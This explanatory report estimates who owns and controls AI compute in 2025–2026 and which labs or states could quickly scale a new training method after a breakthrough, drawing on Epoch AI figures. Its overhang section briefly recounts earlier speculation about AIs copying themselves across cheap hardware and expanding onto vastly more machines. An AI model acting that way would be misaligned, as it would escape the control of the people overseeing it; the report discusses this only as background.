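# Which firms and states hold surplus AI compute and could sprint after a breakthrough

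## What counts as surplus AI compute and what a sprint would be

AI compute is computing capacity on chips built for training and running AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, a few cloud companies, AI developers and state-backed projects bought most of these chips. If someone now found a training method that got far more out of the same hardware, some of those buyers could switch a large part of their chips to it within weeks. Others with just as many chips could not, because their customers have contracts to use the machines or because they have no team that has ever run a training job of that size. How many developers could act on such a discovery at once, and whether a regulator would notice in time, depends on which buyers are able to switch.

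### Chips, units and workloads

Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, its graphics processors or GPUs, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the main alternatives. The newest chips are several times as fast as those from a few years ago, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip, by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each and dividing by the peak speed of an H100. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, measures speed as the number of 16-bit operations a chip's matrix circuits can perform per second. A thousand chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 equal 2,500 H100e.

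One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and developers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ of them a second. Take a million H100e running for 30 days at 40% of peak (an assumption, but communication between chips and breakdowns always cost something):

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with 1 million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

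H100e measures rated speed, which can overstate how a chip performs in practice. Epoch AI warns of this for Huawei's chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Two fleets with the same H100e figure can also differ in memory and in the links between chips, which matters a great deal when all the chips have to work on one model.

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users or for research. A developer's research and development (R&D) compute covers large training runs and many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments, and comparatively little went to the final training runs for released models. A frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, may therefore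 have far more compute than its largest training run would suggest, but nearly all of it is already in use.

### Owning, renting and controlling

Companies often use AI chips they don't own. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google DeepMind gets only some of its parent company's enormous fleet.

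Control of a chip is the power to decide what it computes next month. A cloud company that leases out a chip for three years still owns it, but the customer controls it until the lease ends or a clause lets the company take it back. Within the terms of the contract, the customer can switch the chip from one workload to another. Google decides how to divide its compute among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products, and it can change that division without a lessor's permission. A table of owners is therefore a poor guide to who could move first.

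### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is installed computing capacity that current methods do not fully exploit and a better method could use at once. The worry about such surplus compute comes from an old argument about hardware and methods improving at different speeds. An overhang could form during a pretraining stall, a period in which making the initial training run larger brings little improvement. Chip buyers would keep expanding their fleets because they have orders in place and customers to serve. If someone then discovered a better method, they could use machines that were already running instead of waiting for new chips to be made.

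If a developer's largest training run so far used a twentieth of its fleet, spreading the next one over the whole fleet gives a factor of 20. If the new method also needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, the combined jump is a factor of 200, in a few months and with no new purchases. These figures are hypothetical, but algorithms have delivered large gains before. The wiki of the forum LessWrong cites a report by American presidential advisers on a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware supplied a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. That improvement took fifteen years, though, and a sprint needs a good part of the gain to arrive at once.

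The phrase was in use by 2008, when Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that AI might improve very suddenly. One overhang he had in mind was serial speed. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody knew how to turn the difference into thinking. He separately discussed what he called a resource bonanza, in which an AI gets many more machines without a better algorithm, for instance by renting a bigger cloud. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might then make improvement only ten times faster. The case that matters for chip holders combines the two, with a better method and many more machines arriving together.

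Two years later, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) set out an argument from a talk Sandberg had given with Carl Shulman. It says that the speed of progress after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to, so they have no hardware left to run more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing insight, and once they find it they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. A late breakthrough should therefore lead to a sudden jump in progress. Sandberg added that hardly anybody would expect such an event, so hardly anybody would pay to maintain defences against it.

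These early accounts are about running finished systems. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes AIs copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term by how much hardware people could divert to powerful AI once the software exists. Later writers focused more on training. *Taboo "compute overhang"* says the phrase has no agreed meaning (its author asked friends and got several answers) and suggests that, if it must have one, it should be how far the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says shorter timelines would mean "less of a compute overhang", referring to the pace of progress after the first human-level system. In debates about a legal pause on large training runs, the overhang is whatever would accumulate during the ban, and people dispute how much catching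 up would follow. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* used "overhang" in the ordinary commercial sense, for stock that sellers could not sell.

The training sense is the useful one for deciding who could sprint. It also avoids an objection to the older versions, because a stall would build a new overhang for as long as chip deliveries outpaced good uses for the chips. The objection came from a contributor to *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, who thought that any hardware overhang had probably been used up already and was a one-off anyway. That seems right for spare computers in general, because AI developers have long sought all the hardware they can afford.

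A more recent, related idea does not require a stall. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that take over AI research and keep finding software improvements on existing hardware, with each generation helping to produce the next. The gains come from many successive discoveries, whereas the overhang argument requires only one.

### The stall is a planning assumption

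The overhang scenario does not describe AI in 2026. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2024, when progress in chatbots seemed to slow until developers began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach models to reason. Results picked up again within a year, and AI progress has been fast since then. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026, with AI agents doing much of the troubleshooting. That figure measures activity, not results, but it suggests that OpenAI has not run out of things to try.

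Compute was scarce for most of the year too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that H100 rents were up 40% amid a run on GPUs, and *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices by 17 to 21% from 1 October. But by the start of December, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% in a few weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (财联社 [Cailian Press], 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out such chips, said that large clusters for training big models were still getting more expensive, and a sprint needs large clusters. Most surplus is therefore capacity in use that its holder could move to other work, and only a small part is idle machines.

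### Three kinds of surplus

Surplus compute is capacity that is idle, that a firm or state could reassign from its other projects, or that it could take back from a tenant, and that could therefore soon be moved to a new method.

Idle capacity is the easiest kind of surplus to picture. A startup might take a long lease on a cluster while chips are hard to get, finish a training run, and keep paying for unused machines while it prepares the next one. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' descriptions of startups in roughly this position. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand summary of that report, says one of the resellers earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. The brokers' evidence is anonymous and covers a handful of firms. A startup that resells the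 spare months on its lease also no longer has idle chips, because another customer is renting them.

Reassignable capacity is compute in use for work the holder values less than the new method. In the everyday case, a lab suspends a batch of routine experiments so that one urgent project can use the cluster. Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e, half on R&D and half on inference, as at OpenAI in 2025. If it stops two-thirds of its R&D work and takes a fifth of its inference compute by slowing the service for free users, it frees about 430,000 H100e. If 2% of the fleet were idle, that would add 20,000. How much a lab reassigns depends on how promising the new method looks compared with the work it would displace, and a half-convinced lab will give up experiments long before it sacrifices service to customers.

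Recallable capacity is compute that a tenant is using but the owner can take back under the rental terms, as when a cloud company rents chips by the month and declines to renew. The notice period limits how soon the owner can use the chips. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic handing chips back to SpaceX and mentions a 90-day notice. In that case the tenant chose to return the chips, but an owner recalling them on the same terms would wait three months for the first machine.

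Adding these up across companies can double-count chips. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents could appear in OpenAI's total as reassignable and in Microsoft's as recallable. Only one of them can use it, so an analyst has to count it once, either under the company that would use it or as contested.

### What a sprint is

A sprint is the scaling of a newly found method to very large compute within weeks or a few months, using hardware already installed. A company that has to order chips or finish a building after the discovery may well catch up later, but it takes no part in the sprint. A campus that has only been announced doesn't count, and a half-built one counts only for the halls that are running. This timescale is far longer than in some early writing on overhangs. Yudkowsky imagined a successful AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, but a company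 needs longer because it has to move its own workloads and get unfamiliar code to run across many thousands of chips.

The upper bound on the compute any one holder could use in a sprint is its surplus in H100e multiplied by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the share of peak speed achieved, and the seconds available. The imaginary lab above, with 430,000 H100e at 40% of peak for 60 days, gets about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips available only after 90 days' notice add nothing to that total. A new method might need one enormous training run, thousands of medium-sized runs, or a great deal of inference to generate practice problems. Scattered clusters would suit the last two better than the first.

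An analyst trying to identify possible sprinters should therefore start by counting the chips that are installed and working, then find out who controls them by reading leases and company structures as well as lists of owners. The analyst should then assess whether each controller could get an unfamiliar method running at scale before the window closes. Only those that could should be counted when judging how a breakthrough would affect competition between developers, and how much of it an oversight body could see or stop.

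## How to count the chips and who owns them

No public register lists AI chips and their owners, so analysts work backwards from what the chip makers earn. Epoch AI does this for its AI Chip Owners dataset, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips sold since 2022. Epoch estimates how many chips each maker sold, converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e), divides them among owners, and subtracts those that nobody has installed yet.

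### From revenue to chips

The number of chips sold is the revenue from them divided by their average price. For example, AMD disclosed 2025 sales of $390 million for the MI308X, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI puts the average price at $12,000, which implies 32,500 chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to count because it sells several generations at once and combines their revenue with that of networking equipment under a single data-centre heading. Epoch AI estimates the prices and product mix from press reports and industry analysts.

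Epoch AI now converts chips to H100e using their 8-bit speed, not the 16-bit speed that You and Owen used in 2024, so older and newer figures are not always comparable. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

### Dividing the chips between owners

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign, since through 2025 each company kept essentially all of its own. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest end customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't disclose each one's share.

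Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to estimate how much of Nvidia's sales went to each company. Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia counted chips instead and found a similar pattern for 2024, with Microsoft buying 485,000 and Meta, in second place, 224,000. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, so each company's share of data-centre revenue is a little higher than its share of the total.

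Epoch AI had no comparable analyst figures for most of 2025, so it adjusted the old ones to fit both Nvidia's disclosures and the buyers' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, for instance, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle. It also assumes that discounts get these companies 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer.

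Capital spending is not a stable guide to chip purchases. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculated that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was 26.8 cents for each of those dollars, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. An analyst who assumed the old ratio would have overestimated the five operators' Nvidia purchases that quarter by almost $12 billion.

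Some owners publish enough for a direct count. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It discloses its power capacity and, once a year, its number of chips. Epoch AI uses these disclosures to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the fleet by plausible rental prices and got revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, compared with the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Estimates of the hyperscalers' chips are less certain because those companies don't disclose how much of their spending goes to AI chips.

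Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range. For example, it puts Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025 at 30% to 60%. It then draws a value from every range, calculates the size of each fleet, and repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain, because some of the uncertainty comes from Nvidia's total chip sales, and an error in that total moves both estimates in the same direction.

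### From chips sold to chips running

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. The servers then have to reach a building with enough power and cooling. If this takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. So 4 to 8 million of the H100e sold could not have been used in a sprint starting at the end of 2025.

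The evidence on the delay is mixed. CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in spring 2025, and by the end of the year it was installing tens of thousands of chips within weeks of getting access to a powered building. Microsoft seems to have been slower. In TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes chips in storage that the company could not plug in for lack of power.

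*Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) is much more pessimistic, arguing that Nvidia's growth rests almost entirely on speculative purchases that take buyers years to install. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so with even a one-year delay, only about 7 million H100e would have been running at the end of that year. CoreWeave's record makes it hard to believe that installation normally takes years. But CoreWeave earns nothing from a chip until it can rent it out, and a company as rich as Microsoft can afford to wait longer. A delay of one quarter looks about right for the neoclouds but may be too short for some hyperscalers.

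### The largest owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, thanks to its TPUs. Meta owned roughly a tenth.

That leaves about 6.9 million H100e for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. We can split this roughly by assuming that each company's Nvidia stock is proportional to its 2025 purchases, using Meta's fleet as the reference. This assumption is tolerable because two-thirds of the world's stock dates from 2025. Amazon also has its own chips, including about 500,000 H100e on a single campus in Indiana.

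| Owner | H100e bought by end of 2025 | Share of world total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | about 3.7 million | 18% | rough split |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | about 2 million | 10% | rough split |
| Oracle | about 1.2 million | 6% | rough split |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Epoch AI |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million | 3% | Epoch AI, mostly running capacity |
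| Everyone else, including China | about 4.4 million | 22% | remainder |

An August 2026 Guardian report provides a rough outside check on Microsoft's figure. Based on internal documents, it said the company had about 2.2 million AI chips installed in the middle of the year. Microsoft rejected the report, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports that the count was half of what experts had forecast and only modestly above the 1.8 million chips Microsoft had reportedly planned to have by the end of 2024.

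The gap between this figure and the table is smaller than it looks, because the 2.2 million counts chips rather than H100e. Zitron, who worked on the investigation, writes that most of them were H100s and H200s, with a decent number from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e. If we assume Blackwells were a quarter of the fleet, the total would be about 3 million H100e. That is still low, since Microsoft should have added a good deal of capacity in the first half of 2026. Zitron could not establish whether the documents included chips set aside for OpenAI. If they didn't, those chips could account for much of the gap, as could chips in storage. For now, Microsoft's running capacity is the least certain of the large numbers.

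### Everyone else

Whether ownership is concentrated or dispersed depends a lot on who holds the compute in the last row of the table, "Other". For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assigns around 60% of the compute to the five hyperscalers, smaller amounts to CoreWeave, xAI and official Chinese buyers, and roughly a quarter to "Other". Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of that category.

Neoclouds may own most of this. There are at least dozens of them, and Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are among the larger. Sovereign AI projects, which governments back for national purposes, brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. But companies own most of the projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice. The rest belongs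 to scientific laboratories and to firms that buy chips for their own use. Tesla, for instance, reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

If "Other" totals 4 million H100e, which is near the upper limit, an even split among forty owners would give each 100,000, about as many as xAI's first Colossus data centre had when it set the size record in September 2024. If ten owners instead held four-fifths of the total, they would average 320,000 each, and a few might be able to attempt a serious sprint. The published data are compatible with either split, so an analyst has to count the mid-sized holders company by company.

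The trend is inconclusive. The share held by owners outside the big five fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025, though their holdings more than doubled because the total grew so fast. But Nvidia said its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers.

### Countries and governments in 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) instead counts machines, using public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating.

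In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance in this dataset and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from under 40% in 2019 to about 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities had fallen from about 60% to 15%. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at the American Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance. So a government that wanted to sprint would have to borrow or commandeer company hardware, unless its own machines had grown enormously since then.

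The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It contains about half of Meta's AI supercomputer capacity and none of Apple's. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the true public share was probably even smaller than the dataset shows. The country split also depends on the unit. American systems had nearly eight times the performance of Chinese ones in H100e but less than five times in 16-bit operations, probably because older chips that lack a faster 8-bit mode score lower in H100e.

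Using more recent sales data, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers abroad can rent it over the internet.

### How much of today's stock dates from 2023–2025

The list of owners is a year old, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would mean there were under 600,000 at the end of 2022. About 19.4 million H100e, nearly all of the total, would then have been added from 2023 to 2025.

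If the stock triples in 2026, it reaches 60 million:

19.4 million ÷ 60 million ≈ 32%

Epoch AI estimated the tripling in May 2026, mostly from the hyperscalers' spending plans, and also gave a range of two- to threefold. More recent sales data point to slightly less than a tripling. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers added about 13 million H100e in 2025, so at that rate they would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the recent growth of the whole stock at 2.6-fold a year, which would give nearly the same result. The 2023–2025 build would then be about 37% of the total. If the stock only doubled, as at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, that share would be almost half.

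These figures count chips sold, and nearly all of the older ones should be running by now. If installation takes one quarter and growth is a steady 2.6-fold a year, about 41 million H100e will be running at the end of 2026, and chips sold in 2023–2025 will make up 47% of that. The calculation ignores retirements, which would lower the older chips' share a little.

The newer chips may also have gone to different owners. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its hyperscaler shares because the data were not final, but Google's fleet has surely grown quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google and supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, equal to two-fifths of everything Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may belong to Anthropic, which ordered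 $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up owning 10 to 20% of the 2026 production, so from 2026 on, TPUs can no longer all be counted as Google's.

### How counts go wrong

Joint ventures make it unclear who should be counted as a chip's owner. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI informally assigns such sites to the technology company it thinks is in control. For a study of who could sprint, that works better than going by legal title, but analysts can reasonably disagree about who is in control.

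Double counting rented chips can greatly inflate a total. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Someone adding up press releases could count those chips three times and get 1.5 million H100e. Adding a table of users to a table of owners also double counts chips. Colossus 1, for example, would appear in both, because xAI's parent company owns it and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers, which creates another chance to double count.

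Estimating chip counts from power figures causes larger errors. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, but that phase of the site was still unfinished in April 2026. Even capacity that is already running may mostly serve computing other than AI. According to Zitron, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centred on AI chips. At Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, 12 gigawatts would support more than 10 million H100e, while 2 gigawatts would support about 1.7 million.

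Power figures also depend on where the power is measured, since a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Zitron's figure of 1.993 gigawatts for Microsoft's 2.2 million chips works out to about 900 watts each, while CoreWeave's disclosures imply 1,472 watts for an H100 plus its share of the server and other computing equipment. Zitron's figure therefore probably covers little more than the chips themselves, and it may not measure the same thing as Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts, even though the two numbers are close.

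Finally, chips do useful work at less than their peak speed. At the 40% of peak that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could do the work of 6.4 million H100s running at full peak speed, even if they were all free and in one place. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Memory matters more for inference, and newer chips have improved faster at inference than their H100e ratings suggest. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its H100e grew 2.6-fold. If a new method relied heavily on inference, the owners of the newest chips would have a bigger advantage than their H100e totals indicate.

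## How much of the capacity the frontier labs use and control

The table of owners has no row for OpenAI or Anthropic because they rent nearly all the compute they use. The rows for Google and Meta include many chips that have little to do with frontier models and are used to select advertisements, recommend videos or serve cloud customers. To find out who could move chips to a new method, an analyst also needs to count chips by user.

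### Five estimates for December 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a count of the compute available to each of five labs. The count combines compute for research, training and inference, and it includes idle chips.

| Lab | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | estimated share of Google's running chips |
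| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | estimated share of Meta's running chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | company statements about its Memphis sites |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn this into chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, which leaves it with roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells.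 That mix gives about 945 H100e per megawatt:

1,900 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model also includes some older chips and comes out at 1.74 million. The biggest doubt is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it meant the power drawn by computing equipment. If OpenAI meant whole sites, including cooling, the answer could be as low as about a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which makes the higher reading more believable. (The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies about 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.)

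The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. taekim describes OpenAI's argument in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI had an incentive to make its rival look small, but Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud bill suggests an even smaller fleet than the memo does. The bill was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. This may partly be because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips, or because most of its growth came late in the year. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with 470,000 H100e by December, and that a second in Mississippi probably supplied up to 200,000 more. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total far below a million seems unlikely.

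For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent owns, subtracts those not yet installed and estimates the lab's share of the rest. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running. Its finance chief said around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business, which includes companies paying to use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of that to Meta's Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e that Meta rented. Neither company publishes the split, so these shares are informed guesses, which justifies the wide ranges around the estimates.

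SpaceXAI's capacity is the easiest to count. Its two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e running, and other sites and rentals added perhaps 61,000. The documentation's median estimate for the total is 635,000 H100e, which includes a one-in-three chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

### Is it less than half of the world's compute?

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that these labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Whether that is right depends on how long chips take to install. The labs' total is 31% of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold, 38% of the 16 million running if installation took one quarter, and 51% of the 12 million running if it took two quarters.

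That last figure slightly overstates the labs' share, because it reduces the world's fleet but not the labs' fleets. A longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. If only 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for each, the estimate for DeepMind would fall to about 1.26 million H100e and that for Meta's lab to about 0.84 million. The five labs would then have 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million. OpenAI's figure would also drop a little, since fewer of its chips would be Blackwells.

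The errors in the individual estimates matter about as much as the installation delay. If the errors were independent, the true total would probably be between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33 to 47% of 16 million. So "less than half" is fairly safe if installation takes one quarter, but could easily be wrong if it takes two.

The totals also depend on whether they include the chips that cloud companies use to serve a lab's models. Epoch AI excludes the hardware on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's figure. It includes the chips on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic pays for them, and these made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. A lab may be unable to switch such chips to research, so for a study of sprints it is better to exclude them for both labs. This lowers Anthropic's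 total from 1.19 million to about 1.07 million.

### Renting chips and sharing them with a parent

OpenAI and Anthropic can decide how to use the chips they have under contract. Anthropic's managers can stop a set of experiments, or slow down the service to some customers, without having to persuade an advertising division. Anthropic also has software, which it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", for choosing which work runs on which chips across several clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that Anthropic describes this software as the product of years of investment. At the start of a sprint, Anthropic could use it to move customers' work onto one kind of chip and free another, though the new method would still need code that ran well on the freed chips.

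Labs that rent compute depend on suppliers that are also their competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". They can't easily do that with machines a tenant is already using under a long contract, but they could deliver the next batch late or refuse to expand the deal. Either would hurt a tenant that wanted more chips during a sprint.

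DeepMind has to share Google's compute, but it also has a reserve that labs that rent their compute lack. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 1.1 million of Google's running H100e were used for cloud work unrelated to DeepMind, and Google had promised much of that capacity to customers, including Anthropic. About 0.7 million more were used for internal work outside DeepMind. Google's leadership could transfer half of this internal capacity, around 370,000 H100e, to DeepMind without breaking any customer contracts, though it would annoy the teams that lost it.

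Meta's equivalent is about 0.8 million H100e, mostly used to run recommender systems, the models that pick posts and advertisements. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and Meta credits these systems with much of the recent growth in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Pausing the training of new recommenders for a month would presumably cost Meta far less than switching off those already in use, but Meta doesn't disclose how its chips are split between the two.

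How quickly a lab could start a sprint depends on executives as much as hardware. A lab that rents its compute can start as soon as its own leaders are convinced, while a lab inside a larger company also has to convince the parent company's executives. They can be convinced quickly when they feel threatened. Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a danger to the whole search business in 2023, and in 2025 Meta spent $15 billion to hire the head of the data company Scale AI. An unproven training method might not cause the same alarm in its first few weeks, when a sprint would have to begin. Google also doesn't seem to have much spare compute, since it agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX from October 2026.

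Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models. Epoch AI considers these efforts less mature than Google's or Meta's and has no estimate of their size, but thinks they could have a lot of compute because the two companies are so large. Customers already use much of the compute that Microsoft and Amazon own. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, based on accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, a quarter to a third of all the compute Amazon had bought.

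If, for illustration, each in-house team had a tenth of the compute its parent has bought, Microsoft's would have about 370,000 H100e and Amazon's about 200,000. Microsoft's team would then have somewhat less compute than SpaceXAI, and the labs' share of the world's compute would rise by three or four percentage points. To get much more compute quickly, either team would have to compete for chips with OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among its parent's largest customers.

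### What the labs have signed for

The value of the labs' compute deals is a poor measure of the capacity they have now. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It expects to pay $69.8 billion of that, or 8%, in the twelve months to September 2027. The rest is mostly for machines that Anthropic will use later, many of which don't exist yet.

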